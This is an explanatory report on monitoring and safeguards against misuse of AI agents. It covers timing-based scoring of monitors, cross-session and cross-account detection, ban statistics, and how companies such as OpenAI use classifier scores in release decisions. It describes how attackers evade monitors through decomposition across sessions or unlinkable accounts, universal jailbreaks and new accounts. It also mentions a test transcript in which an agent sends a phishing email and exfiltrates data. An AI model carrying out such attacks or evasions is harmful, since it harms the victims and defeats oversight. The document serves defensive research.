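A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls within a "harm window". The window opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes with the tool call that carries out the attacker's overall goal. In one transcript, the agent drafts a password-stealing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and emails stolen financial data to the attacker at message 68. The monitor gets credit if its first flag comes between messages 25 and 68, but not if it comes at message 14 or message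 71.

Ordinary recall would count all of these flags as catches, because it records only whether the monitor flagged the transcript:

recall = share flagged early + share flagged in the window + share flagged late

A flag after message 68 can't get the stolen data back, although it may lead to a ban that prevents the next theft.

The table gives results for four monitors running on Gemma 4, with thresholds that flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts:

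| What the monitor judges | Decomposition: recall | Decomposition: in window | Injection: recall | Injection: in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| The intent of the whole conversation | 95.6% | 16.6% | No usable threshold | No usable threshold |
| The agent's latest action, given the whole conversation | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% | 94.9% |
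| Suspicious quotes that another model call picks out | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% | 90.0% |

The monitor that judged the intent of the whole conversation had the highest recall on decomposition and the lowest score for timing. It failed on injection because it reacted to the planted instruction even when the agent refused to follow it. At its strictest threshold, it still flagged 63% of the harmless injection transcripts.

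On decomposition, nearly all the flags outside the window came too early. An early flag is still useful if it only starts a closer check, but stopping the agent at the first ambiguous step would disrupt honest users whose work begins in the same way. The researchers examined a sample of 21 early flags. Many were on preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and one came before anything harmful had appeared.

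The scoring rule also penalizes small differences in timing. The monitor that judged intent often flagged a user's request one message before the agent acted on it. When the researchers counted only its ratings of the agent's messages, its timing score rose from 16.6% to 41%. Accepting flags up to four messages early raised the scores of five monitors by 14 to 27 percentage points.

Whether a flag is correct can depend on whether a test scores the agent's actions or the user's account. On most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of the refusal transcripts, in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. The benchmark counts these flags as false alarms because the agent did nothing harmful. But the user had still pursued a harmful project, so the same flags could be correct in a test that scores accounts.

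The timing scores are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the best threshold using the same transcripts they scored. Setting the threshold on separate transcripts lowered Gemma's decomposition scores by about 12 points on average. The start of each decomposition window is also uncertain. The researchers used language models to mark it, and models from two companies marked the same message in only 27 of 40 transcripts.

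A 10% false positive rate would also be far too high for general traffic, where harm is rare. If the limit were 2%, five of the six main Gemma results would have no usable threshold.

### Monitors that remember earlier conversations

A monitor that retains nothing from earlier conversations may miss a harmful project split across several of them, even if its timing is perfect. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) therefore argues for detection that carries information from one conversation to the next.

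A language model given the full history may still be poor at detecting harm spread across sessions. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared a monitor that judged each session separately with one that read the complete log. Both lost about half their recall when the harm appeared only across sessions, although the log fitted easily within the model's input limit. A third monitor, which kept only the 50 most suspicious fragments, did best. This was a small test by a security company, with 54 scenarios in each of its two parts and only Claude models as judges.

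Isak and Dressman use a checklist for each user instead. Experts first divide an attack into its components, which for phishing might be a login page, an email template and hosting instructions. After each session, a language model checks which components the AI agent supplied and adds them to the user's list. The system flags the user once the list contains enough components of one attack. It can detect only attacks that experts have divided up in advance, and the test covered just two.

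Other monitors look for connections between accounts. Brown and colleagues group requests with similar content, whoever sent them. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. When a group contains enough suspicious requests, a language model reviews them together to determine whether they belong to one attack. This adds almost no delay for about 99% of requests.

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) also links requests by content and uses no account information. The researchers trained a small model to recognise pieces of the same harmful project even when the pieces concern different subjects. A second model reduces false alarms from harmless requests that merely share a topic. The system has to keep a searchable record of everyone's earlier requests.

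The studies use different units, so their results aren't directly comparable:

| Study | What counts as one catch | Recall with memory | Recall without memory | False alarms with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isak and Dressman | One user's history | 75.0% | 44.6% | No rate given; precision about 95% |
| Brown and colleagues, 10 harmless conversations per harmful one | One attack campaign | 81.1–87.2% | 75.0% | 2.35–3.09% of harmless conversations |
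| Brown and colleagues, 100 harmless conversations per harmful one | One attack campaign | 65.8% | 55% | 1.47% of harmless conversations |
| Sun and colleagues | One harmful project | Over 76% | Not compared here | Below 0.2% |

Memory improved recall in both studies with a direct comparison. Isak and Dressman describe their test set as balanced. If that means half of the cases were harmful, their checklist wrongly flagged about 3.6% of the harmless ones, compared with 1.8% when the same language model judged each session alone. Some of the gain in recall may therefore have come from flagging more readily.

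Brown and colleagues provide better evidence, because they compared the two kinds of monitor at similar false positive rates. Their monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. However, they count a campaign as caught if the monitor blocks any one of its harmful requests, so an attacker may already have finished much of the work. Detection became harder as harmless traffic grew. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the monitor wrongly refused something in 4.30% of harmless conversations at 85.0% recall. A real service would have a much larger share of harmless traffic.

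The same monitor was also useful against ordinary jailbreaks. Six red-teamers attacked it for two months and often reused variants of an attack in new sessions and under new user IDs, so the monitor had several related examples to compare.

### From flags to action against an account

When one flag is weak evidence, a company can wait for several before it acts against an account. Suppose 1 in 100,000 accounts belongs to an attacker, and a classifier flags 10% of attackers' messages and 0.05% of everyone else's. Each flag multiplies the odds that the account belongs to an attacker by 200:

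10% / 0.05% = 200

If the company considers only the flagged messages, the probability that the account belongs to an attacker is 0.2% after one flag, 29% after two and 99% after three.

This calculation is badly wrong for heavy users because it ignores their unflagged messages. An honest user who sends 100 messages a year has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of getting three or more false flags, while one who sends 5,000 has about a 46% chance. Banning anyone with three flags would therefore mostly punish people for heavy use.

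False alarms also cluster among people with certain jobs. If the classifier wrongly flags 5% of a toxicologist's messages, each flag only doubles the odds of misuse, and the probability of misuse is still below 1 in 10,000 after three flags. The company would need to know something about the user's work to interpret the flags correctly.

Dividing the number of flags by the number of messages is fairer to heavy users, but it also helps attackers who do a lot of ordinary work on the same account. Isak and Dressman's checklist avoids this problem because harmless sessions don't remove anything from the list. But this also means a web developer who builds login pages, writes email templates and sets up hosting could gradually collect every component of a phishing attack. The harmless cases in their test came from public chat logs and failed attack attempts, so the results don't show how often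 this would happen over years of professional use.

Brown and colleagues found a similar problem during red-teaming. Ambiguous examples stayed in the monitor's memory too long and caused many false alarms. The researchers responded by removing duplicates and showing the language model only the most suspicious examples.

Human reviewers can correct some of these mistakes by reading the flagged conversations together. They may find that a toxicologist's flags all come from one ordinary research project, or that several routine technical questions are part of the same attack. They can also choose a milder response than a ban. But reading a long history takes time, so human review is better at stopping the next stage of a project than at blocking the answer that was flagged.

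OpenAI's two-day enforcement test for ChatGPT Agent, which flagged every active red-teamer, in effect measured recall per account. To judge how well the process would work in normal service, readers would also need to know what share of honest accounts it flags and how often reviewers then ban those accounts.

### When a company can't connect the conversations

A person may have several accounts, or use models from several companies, so that no company has the full record. Isak and Dressman tracked one user ID per attacker and did not test their method against attackers with several IDs. They suggest that payment details, devices or network addresses could help link accounts. But such links can be wrong. Students at one university may share a network address, and a monitor that merged their histories could treat unrelated coursework as a single project.

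*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against harmful projects divided between accounts that the company couldn't link. Each defence either failed to stop the misuse or blocked too many harmless requests. This is a good argument for verifying users' identities before giving them access to the most dangerous capabilities, since a better classifier for single messages would not solve the problem.

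Thousands of people may also send requests through a single developer's account on a programming interface. A company that scores the whole account could mistake their separate questions for one suspicious project, and banning the account would cut off all of them because of one person's misuse. Some interfaces also keep no record of a conversation, and the developer decides which earlier messages to send with each request. The company then needs the developer to identify each user consistently before it can build a history for that user.

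Privacy commitments limit what an AI company can store, even when it knows who the user is. Some business customers have agreements that bar the company from storing their conversations. A company could keep only a list of warning signs for each account, which would reveal much less than the full text. But if that list triggered an alarm, reviewers would have no conversations to read and could not easily tell whether the alarm was right.

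## How the scores enter decisions to release a model

After measuring a classifier's recall, a company still has to decide whether the model is safe enough to release. OpenAI first considers what the model could help someone do, then uses the score as one piece of evidence in judging the remaining risk.

### From a capability test to a release at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company decides whether to release a model that could cause severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Before a release, staff test what the model can do, using a version that hardly ever refuses, and put the results in a Capabilities Report. OpenAI wants these tests to have "high precision and high recall", but here the terms describe how reliably the tests detect a dangerous model rather than how reliably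 a classifier detects a dangerous request.

The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from across the company. The group decides whether the model has reached the High or Critical level. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

OpenAI then works out how the harm could happen, and this threat model affects which classifier errors matter most. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI's worst cyber scenarios were an intrusion into industrial control systems, a self-spreading attack on widely used software, and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into international banking systems. Each takes many steps, and an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for every step makes slow and costly progress, so OpenAI concentrated on blocking universal jailbreaks. A classifier miss that an attacker can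 repeat on every step therefore matters much more than one that works once.

OpenAI chooses safeguards for each route to harm. For each safeguard, it also chooses a way to measure how well it works and an "efficacy threshold". A Safeguards Report combines this with an assessment of the remaining risk and the limits of the evidence. OpenAI may argue that the model itself resists jailbreaks, that monitoring will stop misuse before it reaches an unacceptable scale, or that only trustworthy people will have access. Classifier recall mainly supports the argument about monitoring. The safeguards sections of OpenAI's system cards are public summaries of these reports, without details that might help attackers.

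After reading the report, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, request more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can reject the group's recommendation. A board committee oversees these decisions.

OpenAI can reuse safeguards from earlier releases, so a new model doesn't always need a new set of safeguard tests. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models related to Astra, launched with the safeguards OpenAI had described for GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna. Reuse makes sense for a classifier that reads only text, but relying on an old score is riskier for an activation classifier, because OpenAI has to retrain it for each model.

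The acceptable risk can also change. If another company releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, the framework lets OpenAI relax its own requirements. To do so, OpenAI must conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's. A recall that was too low for one release could therefore be enough for a later one.

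OpenAI was changing this process in 2026. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI will halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that a rewrite was under way, a few weeks before OpenAI classed Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. The Financial Times had just reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

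### No minimum recall

OpenAI's 2025 framework does not require a minimum recall or a maximum false positive rate. Safeguards at the High level must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the Safety Advisory Group judges whether they do. The framework's appendix gives examples of how to test safeguards, which OpenAI describes as illustrative and not a definitive checklist. The 95% recall that OpenAI required of ChatGPT Agent's topical classifier applied only to that product, and to recognising biology, not to catching forbidden help.

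Critics have objected to this vagueness. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, calls the High standard "super vague" and says it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) reach a stronger conclusion, which they use as the title of their paper, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*.

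Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a similar structure, and OpenAI notes that its own two reports parallel Anthropic's. The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASL), each with its own safeguards. Anthropic first activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The ASL-3 standard required safeguards that could withstand persistent attempts at misuse, as shown by red-teaming. The standard set no minimum recall or maximum false positive rate either. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and version 3, from February 2026, puts more weight on regular public reports about the risks from its models.

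A minimum recall alone would be a poor rule, because a company could pass or fail it just by choosing different test cases. A more useful commitment would name a test set that outsiders control, a maximum false positive rate on difficult harmless cases, and the amount of expert effort the safeguards must withstand. Without a commitment like this, outsiders can't check whether a company held a new model to the same standard as the last one.

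The release of GPT-5.6 shows how much a release decision can depend on evidence other than classifier scores. OpenAI released the model although its monitor had missed about a fifth of the harmful cyber cases in testing and UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round. It did so partly because the model had failed to carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets without human help. OpenAI also argued that defenders should have the chance to fix flaws before models became better at exploiting them.

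*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes two kinds of argument for releasing a model. One is that the model can't do something dangerous, and the other is that safeguards will prevent people from using it to do so. OpenAI's case for GPT-5.6 in cybersecurity relied partly on each. Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, so the first argument no longer applied and the case for releasing it relied much more heavily on safeguards.

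### Turning a score into a claim about risk

UK AISI has tried to make such arguments more systematic. Its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, published in February 2025, sets out five steps. A company states what its safeguards must prevent and who might attempt it, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence about how well they work, plans how to keep testing them after release, and explains why all this is enough.

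Using the scores to decide whether to release a model is the last and hardest step. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through it for an imaginary company. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The one in this paper is meant to show that an AI model adds less than a fixed amount of expected harm per year. It covers only novices who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm, and defines novices as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

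Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what someone trying to misuse the model would need. Red-teamers then try to get useful answers from the protected system. They can reword requests, split them up and start with the easiest ones. After each hour of work, the company records how many requests each red-teamer has got answered, which gives a curve showing how much dangerous help a given amount of effort yields.

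Red-teamers keep their accounts during this test, because constant bans would leave them little time to look for jailbreaks. Each time a red-teamer would have been banned, the company adds time to their score instead. The amount is based on a separate team's measurement of how long it takes to get a new account past the company's identity checks.

The next step converts effort into risk. Let *p*(pre) be the chance that an attacker succeeds with an unguarded model after a given amount of time, and *p*(post) the chance with the safeguards on. If an attacker makes *Q* requests per day, then *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days without safeguards. Let *E*(*r*) be the extra time needed to get past the safeguards for those requests. Clymer and colleagues assume that:

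*p*(post) at time *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) = *p*(pre) at time *r*/*Q*

In other words, safeguards delay an attacker but don't otherwise change what the attacker can achieve. They reduce risk because some people give up before they finish. If there are *a* attempts per year, each success does *D* units of damage, and *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers persist, the expected damage per year is:

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

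The company calculates this once with the protected model and once for a world without the model. The difference is the risk that the release adds.

An invented example shows how recall enters the calculation. Suppose ten people a year spend at least two weeks on an attack. After that, half of those remaining give up every ten days. The project requires 100 dangerous answers and would take 20 days with an unguarded model, or 60 days without AI. Anyone who finishes has a 1% chance of causing the harm. Each attempt to get an answer past the classifier takes six minutes, attempts are independent, and attackers work eight hours a day:

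| Situation | Days to finish | Attackers who persist that long | Expected successful attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 60 | 4% | 0.004 |
| Unguarded model | 20 | 66% | 0.066 |
| Classifier with 80% recall | 26 | 43% | 0.043 |
| Classifier with 95% recall | 45 | 12% | 0.012 |
| 95% recall, but a universal jailbreak takes 40 hours to find | 25 | 47% | 0.047 |

Raising recall from 80% to 95% cuts the expected number of attacks by more than 70% if attackers have to work for each answer separately. But if they can find a universal jailbreak in 40 hours, the better classifier protects no better than the worse one. The company therefore needs the red-teamers' curve as well as the recall score.

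OpenAI has published recall scores and some search times for jailbreaks, but not a curve of this kind or a maximum acceptable level of expected harm, so an outsider can't put its results into this formula.

### Testing the assumptions

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false and suggest choosing cautious values to compensate, though this works better for some assumptions than for others.

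The model treats attempts as independent. In practice, one person can spend 40 hours finding a jailbreak and post it online, and everyone else can use it immediately. In the example, the expected number of attacks would then return to 0.066 per year until the company fixed the weakness. The number of attempts might also rise, because people who would never have looked for a jailbreak could copy one.

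To allow for a sudden failure, Clymer and colleagues simulate a universal jailbreak that disables all the safeguards at once. With their invented inputs, the risk takes three months to pass the acceptable limit, because attackers still need time to do the rest of the work. A company that can repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month would act in time. However, the simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers.

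Allowing a month to respond fits biology better than cybersecurity, because growing and testing a virus takes weeks even with perfect instructions. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and built a working exploit within 12 hours. An exploit is only one part of a major attack, but a one-month response could still be far too slow. Clymer and colleagues leave fast-moving threats as an open problem.

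The restriction to novices also leaves out many of the people companies worry about. OpenAI's cyber threat model for GPT-5.6 includes criminal groups and mid-tier nation states. Its biology threat model includes experts who want help with known threats. These people may have more skill, money and patience than the red-teamers. If so, the measured effort would no longer be a cautious estimate.

Another assumption is that AI affects risk only by saving time. This fails if a model gives someone an idea they would never have had, or does work beyond their ability, because extra time alone would not have led to the same result. A further assumption is that attackers make the same requests in the same order whether or not safeguards are present. Real attackers could change their plans to avoid the steps that the classifier blocks, so the set of harmful requests has to cover many possible plans.

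The formula also has no term for false alarms. A company could cut the calculated risk to almost zero by blocking all biology requests, and the safety case would still succeed. The company therefore has to consider precision separately, weighing the burden of false alarms on honest users against the reduction in risk.

Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They also warn that combining cautious assumptions can make a safe model look dangerous and burden companies unnecessarily. The method is most useful for identifying which unknown matters most. In the invented example, that unknown is the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, and a company could learn more by spending money on measuring that time than on refining its estimate of average recall.

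OpenAI doesn't yet claim to have complete safety cases of this kind. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star". That document is about risks during training, not misuse by customers.

### Options between release and refusal

A company that isn't satisfied with its safeguards can change the conditions of a release instead of cancelling it. OpenAI made the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol strict enough to block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. It described this as starting cautiously and loosening the restrictions as it learned from real use.

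OpenAI reduced the effect of false alarms on honest users by letting people in ChatGPT and its coding tool retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. This makes each false alarm less harmful, which justifies a lower threshold for flagging prompts. The arrangement is safe only if the weaker model can't give an attacker the same help, so that model needs its own capability tests and safeguards. Retrying also does little for users whose tasks are too hard for the weaker model.

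Another option is to apply stricter rules to suspicious accounts. For accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, Astra refuses most of the dual-use cyber requests it would normally allow, and OpenAI trained a similar stricter boundary for biology. When an account triggers OpenAI's monitoring, OpenAI can also monitor it more closely, prompt the user to apply for trusted access, limit biology or cyber features, or ban the account.

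Stricter treatment of some accounts can be far more precise than stricter treatment of everyone. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. If 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful, its precision is about 2%. Among accounts with earlier warnings, perhaps 1 in 100 requests is harmful, which would raise the classifier's precision to about 66%. The benefit depends on how accurately the company chooses the accounts. If the earlier warnings were false alarms about a malware analyst's ordinary work, stricter treatment would cause more false alarms for that analyst.

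Trusted access goes the other way and loosens the rules for people the company has vetted. OpenAI measured its effect on tasks that defenders need but attackers could also use. The table shows the share of tasks that each model completed under ordinary restrictions and under Daybreak Blue, the looser setting for vetted defenders:

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, ordinary | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
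|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a proof-of-concept exploit | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Attacking a system to test its defences | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

With Daybreak Blue, both models also completed all the tasks that involved finding, analysing and patching flaws. In a separate test of arbitrary cyber requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5%, even with the looser setting. OpenAI takes this as a sign that the setting doesn't unlock everything. But completion rates depend on a model's ability as well as its permissions, so the remaining 96.5% were not necessarily all blocked.

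Trusted access lets a company apply stricter rules to the public while defenders admitted to the programme continue their work. OpenAI began Astra's programme with a limited number of organisations and planned to widen it in phases. Individuals have to verify their identity and turn on stronger account security. For biology, the programme is open to vetted organisations. A capable researcher without a suitable employer could therefore face the stricter public rules for some time.

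The programme also moves part of the risk from the classifier to the vetting process. An attacker who steals a trusted account gets a model that completes 92% of proof-of-concept tasks, and the classifier is supposed to allow those tasks for trusted accounts. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes compromised trusted accounts, and monitoring continues for vetted users. However, recall under the ordinary policy doesn't measure how well the monitor catches the smaller set of requests that vetted users are still forbidden to make. OpenAI would need to test the monitor separately under the looser policy.

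### The dispute over ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent was an early test of whether safeguards could justify a release. According to the AI Lab Watch blog post *ChatGPT Agent*, OpenAI was relying on its safeguards for the first time because it could no longer argue that the model lacked dangerous capabilities. The reasoning monitor's recall on difficult cases was 83.8%, so OpenAI had to explain why the remaining risk was acceptable.

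OpenAI accepted that someone might discover a new universal jailbreak after release. It considered this risk acceptably small because such jailbreaks would be hard to find, people who looked for them might lose their accounts, and its bug bounty and repair team would deal with any that became public.

AI Lab Watch considers the first of these reasons the weakest part of the case. Red-teamers had found vulnerabilities and OpenAI had fixed them, but it was still unclear how hard the next one would be to find. Later testing supports this objection, at least in cybersecurity, where UK AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's systems until the GPT-5.6 release.

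The blog also expresses doubt that bans would work, because a banned user can open another account. OpenAI said it had measures against people who return under new accounts, but it published no data on how well those measures work. Its enforcement test ended when staff banned the red-teamers, so the test doesn't show how many could have come back.

How much this gap matters depends on how long a new account takes to set up. Suppose a classifier has 95% recall, each block carries a 10% chance of a ban, and an attacker needs 100 answers. The attacker would face about 1,900 blocks and 190 bans. If each new account took an hour, the bans would add 190 hours, or almost 24 working days. If it took five minutes, they would add about two. The separate test of bans that Clymer and colleagues propose would measure this directly.

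OpenAI also considered the risk that someone could collect harmless-looking pieces of information over several sessions. It judged this risk to be low because of a test with people who had scientific training but no background in biology. They took 60-minute quizzes about producing anthrax or abrin, a plant toxin, with and without ChatGPT Agent. Average scores on abrin were 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it, and average scores on anthrax were 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it.

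These results are good evidence against a large benefit in an hour. OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect, so it could have missed a moderate one. The test also provides little evidence about someone who spends weeks asking questions, as OpenAI expects a real attacker to do.

Despite its criticisms, AI Lab Watch judged the case to be about as good as those from Anthropic and Google DeepMind and better than those from every other company. Its author is also less worried about misuse through a company's own service than about stolen models or models with harmful aims of their own, partly because people would probably notice serious misuse before it became catastrophic. That argument is stronger for gradual misuse than for a single successful biological attack.

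### What companies have to disclose

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI do not appear to require companies to publish the recall or precision of their classifiers. The state laws focus on having companies publish safety frameworks and report incidents. New York's takes effect in January 2027. The EU code requires more detailed evidence about risks and safeguards, but companies provide it mainly to regulators. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the California law and the EU code.

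In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to publish information about the safeguards for any model above the High threshold, but allows itself to summarise or redact it. OpenAI can therefore publish recall without precision, as it did for GPT-5.6, and still keep that promise.
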